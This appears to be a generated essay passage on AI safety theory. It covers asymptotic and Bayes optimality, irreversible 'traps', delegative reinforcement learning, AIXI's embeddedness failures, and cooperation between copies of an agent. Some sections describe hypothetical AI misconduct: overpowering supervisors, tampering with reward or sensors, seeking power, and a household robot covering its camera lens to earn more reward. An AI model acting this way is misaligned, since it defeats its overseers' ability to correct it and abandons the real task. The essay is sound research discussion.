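Safety in the limit is too weak a requirement. For example, an agent's chance of an irreversible mistake might be 1 in 1,000 at the first step and shrink by 0.1 percent with every step after that. With probability 1, the agent would make only finitely many such mistakes, and after about 14,000 steps its chance per step would be below one in a billion. But it would still have a 63 percent chance of making at least one.

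A commenter on Cohen's essay proposes a bound under which the agent is close to optimal after a stated number of steps, T, except with a small probability that shrinks as T grows. The commenter thinks such bounds are probably available for Markov decision processes but not for general environments. Even where they exist, they permit harm before step T. Vanessa Kosoy replies that delegative reinforcement learning already has a guarantee that is not merely asymptotic, provided the advisor avoids traps. Another participant doubts that such an assumption can hold in the real world. Kosoy thinks it can hold approximately, because most actions that look reasonable have no very important irreversible consequences.

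Bayes optimality applies from the first step, but it gives people reason to trust the agent only if they already trust its prior and its reward.

### AI risks as traps

Kosoy considers traps central to AI risk because an attack on the user, a corrupted reward signal and a harmful self-modification all cause damage that may be irreversible. Each can also remove the means of correcting the damage. An agent that overpowers its supervisors removes the people who would have stopped it. If an agent tampers with its sensors or reward, the signals that would have revealed the mistake become unreliable. An agent that damages its own reasoning may be unable to recognize the damage.

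On this view, a theory that assumes every mistake is reversible leaves out the main dangers of advanced AI.

Kosoy adds that some mistakes are "quasi-traps", which are reversible but cause very large losses. Many known regret bounds depend on how much is lost in the worst possible mistake. If a household robot can make one mistake that takes a year to repair, the bound becomes weak for everything else it does.

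Delegation doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the advisor may not be safe either. For example, the advisor might need a beneficial AI's help to stop a harmful one. Kosoy has therefore extended the theory to advisors whose policy carries a small risk of disaster.

The standard theory defines value in terms of the reward the agent receives, so an agent that seizes control of its reward and sets it to 1 forever achieves the highest possible value. A corrupted reward signal is a trap only if value is defined as something other than received reward.

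### When the reward is wrong

Both standards take the reward as given. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that even a policy that is optimal in the real environment might be catastrophically misaligned, because nobody knows how to specify exactly what we want. An agent following such a policy would maximize the reward as specified, even where that differs from what we want.

Suppose a household robot gets its reward from a program that checks the camera image for dirt. Cleaning earns 0.8 on average, since some dirt always remains, while covering the lens earns 1. As long as the robot can cover the lens, a robot that keeps cleaning earns 0.2 less than it could on average, so it is not asymptotically optimal. A Bayes-optimal robot covers the lens once it is confident enough that doing so earns more. Continuing to clean is then a mistake under both standards, and a robot that learns better is more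 likely to stop cleaning.

Ebtekar and Cohen also cite arguments that a capable reward maximizer would seek power over whatever affects its future reward. Their Golden Handcuffs agent leaves unfamiliar schemes to its mentors, so it doesn't have to identify which schemes its designers would dislike.

### An agent outside its world

Both standards also place the agent outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention the common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game. Events in the game can affect what the player sees but can't directly alter the player. Similarly, nothing in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy, so the theory can't directly describe harmful self-modification. AIXI also can't consider a world that contains AIXI, because its own behaviour is harder to compute than any environment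 in its class.

The most obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions together with its percepts, using one universal prior over whole histories. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and show that it can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will equal the action, because a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting actions well even if it predicts rewards badly.

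This failure may never occur in practice. The action sequence that causes it comes from an imagined adversary, no program can generate it, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the agent's probabilities are rescaled so that they always add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. They leave open what happens in environments that involve chance.

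They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which can include agents like itself among its hypotheses because it uses a reflective oracle. But it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops this approach for multiple agents and proposes such agents as a model of current AI agents, whose networks also predict both actions and observations. Placing the agent inside its world can change which action is best. Suppose two copies of an AI system each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own does better by defecting, whatever it expects the copy to do. An agent that treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of the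 copy's expects 0.6 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. Decision theorists have long disputed whether cooperating is rational in such cases, and neither standard settles the question.

### Do idealized agents matter in practice?

Genewein and colleagues themselves list several reasons for doubt. Attempts to derive scalable algorithms from the theory have had little success. The theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and someone may build an ASI before the theory catches up.

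They reply that thermodynamics doesn't directly show how to build a modern engine either. They also see some theoretical support for current practice, because training a large model to predict very diverse data approximates the predictor inside AIXI. Ebtekar and Cohen also consider AIXI a suitable model of advanced AI because large neural networks, like AIXI, favour simple explanations.

The comparison with thermodynamics is only partly convincing. An engineer can calculate the maximum efficiency of a heat engine from two temperatures, but nobody can calculate how well AIXI would do on a given benchmark. Feder and Urbanke come closer to what the engineer does, because they knew the prior and could calculate what a Bayes-optimal predictor would do, then compare a real network with it. Akke and colleagues compare models with a Bayesian reference to find out how the models go wrong, but they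 don't claim that the reference is the best possible policy.

Asymptotic optimality has not led to measurements of this kind. Its most useful practical results are negative, and developers can use them without building or approximating an ideal agent. If endless exploration ends in destruction or incapacity wherever the danger persists, developers can reject it as a design goal.
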